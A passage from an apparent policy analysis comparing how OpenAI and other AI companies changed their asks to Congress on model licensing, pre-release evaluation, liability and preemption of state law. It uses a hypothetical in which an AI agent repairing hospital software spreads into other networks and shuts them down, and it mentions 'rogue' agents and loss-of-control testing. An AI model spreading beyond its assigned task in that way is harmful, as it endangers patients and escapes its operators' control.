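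The mandatory gate in Lehane's post is one that OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, which had to pass it before wider use inside the company. Lehane didn't ask Congress to require such a gate, although The Next Web listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the things OpenAI wanted Congress to impose. He also didn't say who would enforce the shared safety bars. If Congress wrote a bar for biological weapons and gave CAISI the power to apply it, the virus model would stay off the market, but if the bars were voluntary standards, the developer would decide whether to release it.

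### OpenAI's case against approval

The blueprint mainly argues that an approval process would interfere with iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. If every new version had to wait for permission, the company and the public would learn more slowly. OpenAI therefore wants the law to specify when a changed model needs a new evaluation and to limit how long each evaluation can take.

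This argument isn't new, and it can't fully explain why OpenAI stopped asking for licensing. In the 2023 hearing, Altman told Senator Christopher Coons that building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. He also recommended a licensing agency at that hearing, so he evidently thought gradual release and licensing were compatible. They could be if, for example, an agency approved a major new model once and left later updates alone unless they crossed a defined threshold.

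OpenAI also argues that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". CAISI is small and still building its staff, and even a well-funded agency makes mistakes. If CAISI wrongly blocked a model that could find security flaws in hospital networks, the hospitals would lose that help while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. Lehane also wrote in July that a testing framework should get advanced models to government and critical infrastructure defenders quickly. These worries are reasonable, especially when the evidence of danger is ambiguous, but they are much weaker in the virus case, where the testers have found a specific and serious problem and the developer refuses to fix it.

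In its blueprint, OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", yet it leaves each release decision to the lab that built the model. Its answer seems to be that CAISI would supply the facts and elected officials could then write stricter rules. But the developer could release a model the day after an alarming evaluation, while Congress would need months at best to pass a law in response.

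### The Institute for Security and Technology's markup

The blueprint pleased some people who had wanted more from OpenAI. The AI newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, warned that implementation details mattered a lot but concluded that the document "exceeds expectations a lot". The Institute for Security and Technology examined those details in a markup, considering what the government would need to make each provision work.

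Its most important criticism is that the requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because CAISI can't block a release and developers can go ahead if it misses the deadline. Suppose the law gave CAISI sixty days for each evaluation, and CAISI had enough staff to complete four in that time. If five labs submitted models in the same week, one of them could legally release its model without a finished evaluation. Congress could also weaken the system by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing anything.

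Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely. A middle course would be to let CAISI extend the deadline when early results point to a severe risk. In the virus case, the evaluators would then finish their work, although the developer could still ignore them. OpenAI's blueprint has no such extension.

The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that many of the necessary tests don't exist. Experts haven't agreed on how to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even the methods for judging biological and cyber risks remain unsettled. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing methods later, partly with the companies it would be measuring. Several of the blueprint's duties also depend on the term "severe risk", which is undefined. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after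 Congress passed it, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

That gap would be at least as serious for a license. An agency can do some good by publishing an unreliable test's results along with the doubts about them, but to decide whether a company may release a product, it needs a test good enough to defend in court. Current science therefore gives some support, for now, to OpenAI's preference for advice over approval. It gives less support to a permanent rule against blocking releases, because the tests may improve. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to take on "new responsibilities" as risks become clearer, but it doesn't suggest that approving releases could be one of them.

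The institute also questions who should do the testing. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors, but the government would largely have to build that industry from nothing. With only about five frontier labs to assess, the institute thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently itself. It also worries that if Congress overrode state laws before building the evaluation system, there could be a period with neither in effect.

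### Did other companies follow the same path?

Microsoft proposed a more detailed licensing system than Altman did. On May 25, 2023, nine days after his testimony, it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which recommended that a new agency license the most capable foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products run on. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and experts inside and outside the company would test each model before release. Microsoft also wanted licenses for the data centers that run these models. Under this plan, the regulator could have blocked the release of the virus model.

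Two years later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified alongside Altman. When Cruz asked about prior approval, according to Lima-Strong's transcript, Smith agreed with Altman and said that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. Smith was more supportive of government standards than Altman was. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set them, Smith said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

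Microsoft's change is in one way clearer than OpenAI's. Altman made his strongest statements about licensing in reply to senators, some of whom had practically suggested the answer. Microsoft proposed licensing in a policy paper, where it had time to choose its words. Smith's 2025 remark was shorter and more offhand, but it is hard to reconcile with a proposal to require licenses for developers.

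In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee that new models should have to pass demanding safety tests before public release, with outside experts and government national security specialists doing some of the testing. By March 2025 Anthropic was asking for this only if there was evidence of critical national security risks. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency law under which large developers would publish their safety frameworks and test results but would not need approval to release a model.

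Under the 2023 version, the virus model would fail and stay unreleased. Under the July 2025 version, the developer would have to report what it had tested for and what it had found, and lying would be illegal. Anthropic kept talking about catastrophic risk while it asked for weaker rules. In June 2026 it asked for stronger ones again, in a framework that included ways for the government to block releases.

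Only part of the industry had asked for licensing, so the industry as a whole did not abandon it. Google had not asked for licensing, and in 2023 it opposed a Department of AI. Meta doesn't appear to have asked for licensing either. In 2023 it was letting outside developers download and modify its Llama models, and a license requirement for each powerful model would have been awkward because Meta can't recall a model after people have copied it.

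### Reversal, exaggeration or partial return?

OpenAI reversed its position on whether the government should have the power to stop a release. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could keep a model off the market and put its developer out of business. In 2025 he called prior approval disastrous, and in 2026 OpenAI asked Congress not to give CAISI the power to stop a release. This changed the substance of the rules OpenAI asked for. Releasing the virus model would be illegal under the rules Altman described to Kennedy, but OpenAI's later proposal would allow it after an evaluation and some disclosure.

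The best defense of OpenAI's consistency is that people have exaggerated what Altman asked for in 2023. He wanted to require licenses only for systems much more powerful than GPT-4, and to protect startups and open-source developers. Cruz asked him about an approval process for AI in general, which someone could consider disastrous while still supporting licenses for a handful of future models.

That defense works fairly well for the May 2025 hearing, but it can't explain the blueprint. By June 2026 OpenAI was reporting "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" and listing biological misuse among the dangers of increasingly capable models. Altman had said a license would be necessary under these sorts of conditions. OpenAI also wanted its evaluation requirement to cover only the most capable systems, so it no longer had to worry that approval rules would apply to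 everyone else. It could have brought back its original, narrow license proposal, but it chose to rule out blocking instead.

Altman's written testimony offers a better argument for continuity, though his spoken answers weaken it. In 2023 the testimony gave Congress a strong option, licensing, and a weaker one, "registration", under which companies would have told the government about their most powerful models, had outsiders test them and published the results. The June 2026 blueprint asks for much the same thing as registration, with CAISI as the tester, so OpenAI could be seen as returning to the weaker option. But Altman chose licensing each time a senator asked him about it. When Graham asked whether these tools should be licensed, Altman said, "We've been calling for this."

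The 2026 texts partly return to OpenAI's 2023 position. They restore compulsory testing, which had disappeared from the company's requests in 2025, but not licensing. The new testing proposal named an agency and included yearly audits and assessments of models that companies use only internally. In those respects OpenAI was asking for more than it had in 2023, or at least had thought it through further.

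OpenAI may yet support a government veto over unsafe models. In September Lehane promised to support serious bills "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". That month IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress in public and in private while Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune negotiated over legislation. Senators were also circulating the draft that would let the government block unsafe models. Supporting that provision would put OpenAI close to what Altman told Kennedy in 2023. If it praises the rest of the bill but works to remove that provision, its objection to a government veto will be much harder to explain as a worry about CAISI's inexperience.

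## Has what companies want on liability changed?

When no agency can keep a dangerous model off the market, the people it injures may still be able to sue the company that built it. Suppose a developer publishes a safety plan and follows it exactly. A hospital chain uses the developer's AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to repair some software. The agent spreads into other hospitals' networks and shuts them down, and 120 patients die. A company can defend its preferred liability rule in the name of safety or of beating China, but the choice of argument doesn't change whether the patients' families would get compensation under that rule. Liability is therefore a good test of whether a company has changed its position or only its wording, provided it has made clear which claims it wants to allow.

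The families would ordinarily sue for negligence under state law. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. Following a published plan would help the developer's defense, but a jury could still find the plan inadequate. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, even though radios were not yet customary in the industry.

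Legislatures can also create new liability by statute, which usually makes suing easier. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals and state attorneys general sue under federal law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would allow strict liability claims, in which plaintiffs would generally have to show that the product was defective but not that the developer was careless.

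The RISE Act, another 2025 bill, would create a safe harbour shielding developers from some claims over errors that arise when doctors and other professionals use AI in their work. The text on Congress.wiki has exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

In a state enforcement suit, an attorney general sues a company for breaking a statute. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes one such statute, SB 315, which state officials would enforce and which gives injured people no right to sue. A penalty under such a law would not compensate the families, and the attorney general would have no case if the developer had met every requirement.

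### OpenAI's position from 2023 to 2026

Senator Blumenthal raised liability at the start of the May 2023 hearing. "When AI companies and their clients cause harm, they should be held liable," he said, according to Hendrix's transcript. He called Section 230 a past mistake that Congress should not repeat. That US law shields online platforms from most liability for what users post.

Altman told Senator Lindsey Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, and agreed that companies should bear clear responsibility. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already. He said he would welcome clearer laws, and that users and businesses building on a model share responsibility with its developer. Altman gave up one possible legal defense in these answers, but he didn't ask Congress for any particular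 liability rule.

In March 2025 OpenAI did ask for protection from liability. Lehane proposed that companies joining the voluntary federal partnership receive "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill the governor had vetoed in 2024. He argued that these protections would free companies from the uncertainty created by "some state-based liability regimes".

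Lehane did not say how far those protections should go, but the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed the following year was much more specific. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) relayed Wired's report that the company supported SB 3444, and Fortune reported it a week later. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in February.

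According to its official synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. The shield would therefore block negligence claims against developers over the largest disasters, including those in which someone used AI to make a biological or nuclear weapon. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

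Oddly, the shield would apply only when the harm was large enough. With 120 deaths, the families could not sue for negligence over the hospital failure. They could if it had killed 99 people, seriously injured nobody else and destroyed little property, because that harm would fall below the bill's threshold.

There is a reasonable case for limiting what a company can owe after an enormous accident, since no insurer will cover an unlimited loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of nuclear plant operators but requires them to carry insurance to compensate victims. The synopsis of SB 3444 includes no such requirement.

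A developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow European Union safety rules or by reaching a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The second option is close to the exchange Lehane proposed in 2025. By supporting SB 3444, OpenAI therefore seems to have continued its 2025 request, although this time a state legislature would have granted the protection.

On May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly, the bill returned to the state Senate's Assignments Committee, where Illinois bills go when they miss a deadline. Eleven days later, OpenAI published its federal blueprint, in which it rejected "blanket safe harbors" and wrote that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms".

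SB 3444 is hard to reconcile with preserving accountability for severe harms, because those are the only harms it covers. OpenAI could fairly argue that the bill was never a blanket safe harbour, since it had conditions and left reckless developers exposed. Whether OpenAI changed its position between April and June depends on the meaning of "accountability", which the blueprint doesn't define. If it means that injured people can recover their losses from a careless developer, OpenAI's position changed. If it means only that regulators can fine a company for breaking safety rules, OpenAI could support both texts without contradicting itself. OpenAI did, however, choose SB 315 rather than SB 3444 as one of the state measures Congress should build on.

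### The hospital case under OpenAI's proposals

| Rule | Could the families recover from the developer? | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Yes, if they prove carelessness | How a court would divide blame between the developer and the hospital chain |
| March 2025 request, if the developer had joined | Possibly not | Whether the protections cover suits by injured people |
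| SB 3444 | Only if the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Whether relying on a weak plan could count as reckless |
| June 2026 blueprint | Probably, if they prove carelessness | Whether federal law would override negligence claims, and which narrower safe harbours OpenAI would accept |

Under the March 2025 request, the developer's published plan wouldn't matter much, because the developer would get its protection by joining the federal partnership. Lehane didn't say whether it would lose that protection if it ignored what federal testers found. On a narrow reading, he wanted to exempt members only from state laws written for frontier models, so the families could still sue for negligence. On a broader reading, preemption was one of several protections, and the others could include immunity from the families' suit.

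One of the general principles in Lehane's submission makes the broader reading somewhat more likely. He wrote that developers should have freedom in exchange for following technical standards and "being held accountable when they don't". A company that followed the standards, like the developer in this case, would seem to owe nothing under that bargain. But Congress couldn't have enacted this principle without settling who could sue and for what.

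Under the June 2026 blueprint, the developer would probably escape penalties because it followed its plan, unless a regulator decided that its safeguards weren't "appropriate". The families would then depend on their own negligence claim.

Federal preemption could take that claim away. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", and negligence law comes mostly from state courts. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked a patient's negligence claim. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), it allowed a suit over a boat engine to proceed. The federal law in that case overrode state laws and regulations on boat safety but expressly preserved common-law liability. Congress could settle the matter for AI with one sentence preserving claims for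 damages under state law. OpenAI doesn't say in its blueprint whether Congress should include that sentence.

The word "blanket" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's statement would rule out a law that gave every frontier developer immunity, but it might allow one that gave immunity only to companies that had passed their yearly audit. The developer in the hospital case would probably qualify. So the June text is more favorable to the families, but how much more depends on wording that OpenAI hasn't supplied.

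### What the other companies have asked for

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 outright. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that good transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the bill's protection, since reckless developers would have remained liable. Anthropic could have benefited from this shield, so its opposition is better evidence of what it wants than a general statement about responsibility. Its June framework also rejects safe harbours.

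Google's March 2025 principle was that developers shouldn't be liable for their customers' misuse. In the hospital case, the developer could use it to argue that the hospital chain had given the agent too much access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposed nearly the opposite in a model bill. The bill would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially and unforeseeably altered the AI model, and would void contracts that push the developer's liability onto its business customers. It would also prevent developers from arguing in their defense that the AI model had "acted on its own".

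Microsoft and Meta have been less specific. In September 2023 Brad Smith praised a framework by Blumenthal and Hawley that included a right for injured people to sue AI companies, but praising the outline doesn't mean he was asking for every provision in it. Meta objected to SB 1047 partly because of the liability it could create for developers who release open models. Neither company appears to have published a general liability proposal detailed enough to apply to the hospital case.

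A House discussion draft could prompt companies to say more clearly what they want on liability. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The hospital developer could not then defend itself by showing that it had carefully followed its plan.

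Trahan had supported a different approach in June. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explained that the Great American AI Act would impose civil penalties and court orders on large developers that broke its rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. A developer that complied with every rule would not face those penalties, but the CLAIM Act could still make it pay.

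OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta don't appear to have taken public positions on the CLAIM Act. Companies often wait for a formal bill before taking a position, so their silence doesn't mean they oppose it. The draft would be hard to reconcile with Google's 2025 position if it made developers liable for customers' misuse. OpenAI's June statement is compatible with either supporting the draft or wanting to keep the ordinary negligence standard. The companies may have to choose soon, since EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported in November that Democrats were preparing liability legislation after winning both chambers of Congress.

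### Is liability the main check left?

The companies' best argument against state-by-state liability is that a developer releases the same model in every state. Courts in one state might punish a developer for omitting a safeguard that officials in another considered unnecessary, and a startup could struggle to defend itself in many courts at once. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told senators that AI could lead courts to reach inconsistent results and "penalize the wrong actors".

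That is an argument for one national rule, but it doesn't establish how protective the rule should be. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would create a federal right to sue. Stan reported that the draft senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care on developers. In 2025 OpenAI asked for national uniformity and liability protection together, but the case for uniformity does little to support liability protection. Carmakers also sell the same car in every state, and they face negligence suits under state law.

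Critics of liability shields argue that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies invest in safety when no regulator can require it. Senator Dick Durbin made this argument for the AI LEAD Act in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. For example, if a $30 million safeguard reduced the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent an expected $40 million of damage. A developer that expected to pay for the accident would save money by installing the safeguard, but one with immunity would have only reputational and ethical reasons to do so.

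This argument was strongest against OpenAI's March 2025 package, which combined voluntary testing with liability protections. A company could have refused to fix a problem that federal testers found and, on the broad reading, still been immune from lawsuits over the result. The argument is weaker against the June 2026 blueprint, which has compulsory evaluations, audits and penalties.

The Trump administration has also treated liability as a substitute for new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. But existing law may not do this well. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be or on who pays when an agent causes damage. The main federal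 hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a human did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc).

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill to close part of that gap. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Edward Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

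Even a clear liability law would have limits. If an accident caused $500 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $50 billion, the developer would have a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the harm. Compensation also can't bring back people who were killed. Both limits support Lehane's July 2026 argument for preventing harm.

But OpenAI's own plan for prevention depends partly on liability, because CAISI could advise developers but not overrule them. If CAISI had warned that the hospital agent could spread between networks and the developer had released it anyway, that warning would be powerful evidence in the families' negligence suit. This risk would give the developer a strong reason to listen to CAISI before release. A safe harbour could remove much of that reason.

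## Is overriding state law a new demand?

In the hospital case, one clause in a federal law could block the families' negligence claims. The same clause could also end a state's safety audits or its rules on chatbots for children, or it could leave all of these in place. The effect of preemption depends on which state laws it overrides, for how long, and what federal duty replaces them.

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. If Congress overrides that law, whether a developer can legally dismiss its auditor depends on what Congress puts in the law's place.

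| Federal replacement | Has the developer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| A duty to publish a safety plan | No, provided it publishes one |
| A yearly audit, plus a government test before release | Yes, and it must also submit its next model for testing |

A company could campaign for any of these under the slogan "one national standard". The strongest replacement would give the public more protection than the state law did, so a company that supports preemption isn't necessarily asking for weaker rules. But if models become more dangerous and the state wants to require something stricter than an audit, even that federal law may forbid it. A three-year override would make the state wait, while a permanent one would leave the decision to Congress indefinitely.

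### Silence in 2023

When Altman testified in May 2023, there was little state AI law for companies to oppose. Illinois had a law on employers' use of AI to analyze video interviews, for example, but no state regulated frontier models. California's SB 1047, the first frontier-model bill to advance far, was introduced in February 2024. In 2023, Altman and Microsoft proposed licensing by a federal agency, and the published accounts of Google's comment to NTIA that year mention no request about state law.

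The demand to preempt state AI law seems to be new after 2023, but there are some reasons to think the companies' preferences didn't change. Large companies had already wanted preemption in other fields. In 2019 the chief executives of 51 of them, including Amazon and IBM, asked Congress for a national privacy law that would override state ones. And when SB 1047 came close to passing in August 2024, OpenAI opposed it, arguing in part that Congress should set the rules for frontier models. This was the first serious state bill OpenAI had faced, so its opposition probably doesn't reflect a change of mind about state regulation.

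Altman might also have got some preemption in 2023 without asking for it. Courts sometimes infer that a federal licensing system leaves no room for state rules on the same subject. In a 1983 case about nuclear power plants, the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, although it let California's moratorium on new plants stand because the state's reason for it was economic. A court might have treated a federal license for AI models similarly. Nobody seems to have asked Altman whether he expected that, and he may equally have expected states to add their own requirements.

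### The March 2025 bargain

In OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane put the number of state bills proposed that year at "781 and counting," and he listed preemption first among his proposals. He presented preemption as a trade in which AI companies would give the government "learnings and access" through a voluntary partnership and get relief from the state bills in return.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's submission how much state law he wanted overridden. The figure of 781 covers AI-related bills of every kind, many of which had nothing to do with frontier models. But for participating companies he specified only preemption of state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047. On that wording, a state law against deepfake pornography would still have applied to OpenAI. Elsewhere he complained that state laws might reduce the training data available to American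 developers, a problem that would need a wider override to solve.

The override would also have depended on membership. Preemption normally removes a state law for everyone the law covers, but Lehane offered it to "participating companies". If OpenAI had joined the partnership and Anthropic had stayed out, a state could have demanded an audit from Anthropic but not from OpenAI. That makes the partnership less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that declined would have been exposed to any laws the states passed next. Joining would have required little, since Lehane didn't specify any tests for members' models or any information that members had to hand over.

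No state had a frontier safety law in force at the time, and California didn't enact SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, until September 2025. The bargain would therefore not have repealed any frontier safety law, but it would have stopped states from regulating members in future. The developer in the audit example could have joined the partnership and refused every outside audit without breaking any law, so the bargain is close to the design that overrides state law without replacing it.

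Google's submission from the same day also paired preemption of state frontier AI laws with voluntary federal testing. But Google didn't make preemption conditional on testing, so a company that skipped the tests would still have escaped the state rules.

### The fight over a moratorium

Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was much broader than what either company had described. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could not have enforced laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, though they could have kept laws that helped the industry. The moratorium would have covered state rules on software that screens job applicants as well as rules on frontier models. Companies would not have had to join a partnership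 or do anything else in return. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced all of these state laws with "essentially nothing".

Senate supporters tried a five-year compromise, but in July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The moratorium's backers then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it in December, according to a footnote in Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026).

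OpenAI's position on the moratorium was less definite than its March request. At the Senate hearing on May 8, before House Republicans had published their text, Cruz asked Altman about a ten-year "learning period" for the states. Altman replied that he wasn't sure what that meant, but liked the idea of one federal approach with a light touch. He also said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Those answers fit the moratorium's purpose, but they don't amount to support for a ten-year ban with no federal rules. Other companies went further in private. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

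Anthropic publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that June that it was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology moving so quickly, and warned that it could leave the country with no state action and no national policy. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test for serious risks and reduce them. He accepted that such a standard could supersede state laws once Congress had passed it.

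So Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed less about whether there should eventually be a single national rulebook than about what Congress had to put in it first. Under Amodei's version, the developer in the audit example would have had to publish its safety practices before it was exempt from the state's audit. That is the weaker-replacement design, and it would have been a bad trade for a state with an audit law. But in June 2025 no state had an audit law, and a national disclosure rule would have been stricter than anything in force.

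The White House returned to the subject in March 2026 with a legislative framework. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and keep control of zoning for AI infrastructure, but would not let them regulate AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The distinction between developing a model and using it became the main point of dispute in the House a few months later.

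### Reverse federalism

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism". California, New York and Illinois had worked out common rules for frontier developers, and under the proposal Congress would adopt the core of those rules nationally and then override the state versions.

OpenAI said a federal law should contain at least seven elements. Developers would evaluate their models for severe risks and add safeguards, publish safety frameworks and reports, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents, and protect unreleased model weights (the files that contain what a model has learned) from theft. The law would also protect whistleblowers and give regulators a way to punish violations. OpenAI also wanted a mandatory CAISI evaluation for the most capable models. "With this comprehensive federal framework in place", Congress would preempt state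 laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would continue to make policy on youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.

In the audit example, this is the strongest of the three designs because the developer would break federal law by dismissing its auditor. The March 2025 bargain would have allowed the dismissal. OpenAI also wanted relief in 2025 from bills that states had not yet passed, but in 2026 it wanted Congress to create a replacement before overriding any state law.

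The demand for one federal rulebook stayed the same, and so did its effect on a state that wants to go further. In 2028, for example, a state might pass a law letting its officials halt the release of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The March 2025 bargain would have blocked that law for any developer in the partnership. The June 2026 blueprint would block it for every developer, because the law concerns the same frontier risks as the blueprint. OpenAI doesn't want CAISI to have the power to halt a release either. The companies' duties increased, but only Congress could decide whether to increase them again.

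California's law was already in force by June 2026, so part of what OpenAI offered in exchange for preemption was to do under federal law what state law already required of large developers. Still, the federal version could be a good deal more effective in practice. Bullock, who works at LawAI, points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can comply with California's law by publishing a minimal safety framework written in general terms. A federal department with the power to write detailed rules could set a minimum standard for what those frameworks contain. It would also be better placed to stop developers from hiring the most lenient auditor.

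In July Lehane added a version that doesn't need Congress. If states passed laws that "mirror one another", he wrote, they would create a "de facto national standard". The three core elements he named were disclosure of risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He accepted that a legislature might have to add other provisions to win votes, but he warned against "policy creep" and said that states shouldn't be asked to manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. OpenAI was therefore asking states to limit their own laws although no federal law required them to.

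His point about expertise is strong. A state agency can't see classified intelligence about weapons programs, and few could hire enough specialists to test a frontier model. But his argument about the patchwork is weaker if the states are converging. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours. The heavy burden of a patchwork would come mostly from laws that states haven't passed yet, and some of those might impose the stricter duties that Congress is slow to adopt.

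### The Great American AI Act draft

Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Trahan had favored more oversight of AI. Bullock called the draft a true compromise that "everyone hates".

The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) explains that these companies would also have to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them twice a year. These private bodies would check whether a developer had obeyed the law and whether its safeguards were good enough. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

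In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce laws of general application and laws about what happens after a model's release. Unless Congress acted, both the restriction on states and the federal duties on transparency and audits would expire after the three years.

Lawyers disagree about how many state laws would be overridden. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also named a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. Samp and colleagues think laws on companion chatbots would be unaffected, because those laws concern products already on the market.

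Bullock is less sure. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children. This looks like a rule about a product in use, but the draft defines development to include choosing training objectives and fine-tuning. If a company could realistically comply only by training its model differently, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock compares this to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. The state couldn't regulate how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court held that the sales ban effectively did so.

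Demand Progress, a campaign group, makes a broader version of the same argument, which probably goes too far. It argues that the companies' own safety frameworks describe most safety work as happening in training, with filters added afterwards as a weak last defense, so almost any rule about an AI system's behavior could be recast as a rule about development. But "specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to", the phrase Congress has used in other laws, and the draft expressly protects rules on deployment. Still, no existing preemption law uses "specifically regulating", so courts would have no direct precedent, and states and companies could spend much of the three years finding out what it meant.

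Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He worried mainly about the state laws of 2027, 2028 and 2029, which might respond to dangers that nobody had taken seriously in 2026. He would have accepted Congress overriding state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports, but only where it enacted federal rules on the same subjects.

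### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

Obernolte and Trahan moved toward that exchange on July 23, when they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a rewrite of the frontier safety part of the June draft. Representative Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

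In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill. They had not published its text, so Stan relied on Reuters' account of its terms, which came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws that would fall | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic frontier risks | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished |
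| For how long | Three years | No expiry date in the official summary | Not reported |
| Main federal duties | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year | Similar duties that increase with a company's size, with yearly audits | A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
| Power to stop a model | Attorneys general could seek court orders against violations | Temporary emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Government could block certain models, and developers could challenge it in court |

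*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would sort developers into three tiers. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model. Those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A licensed verification organization would continually assess companies with $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. These companies would have 14 days after receiving an assessment to explain in writing how they would carry out the recommended fixes.

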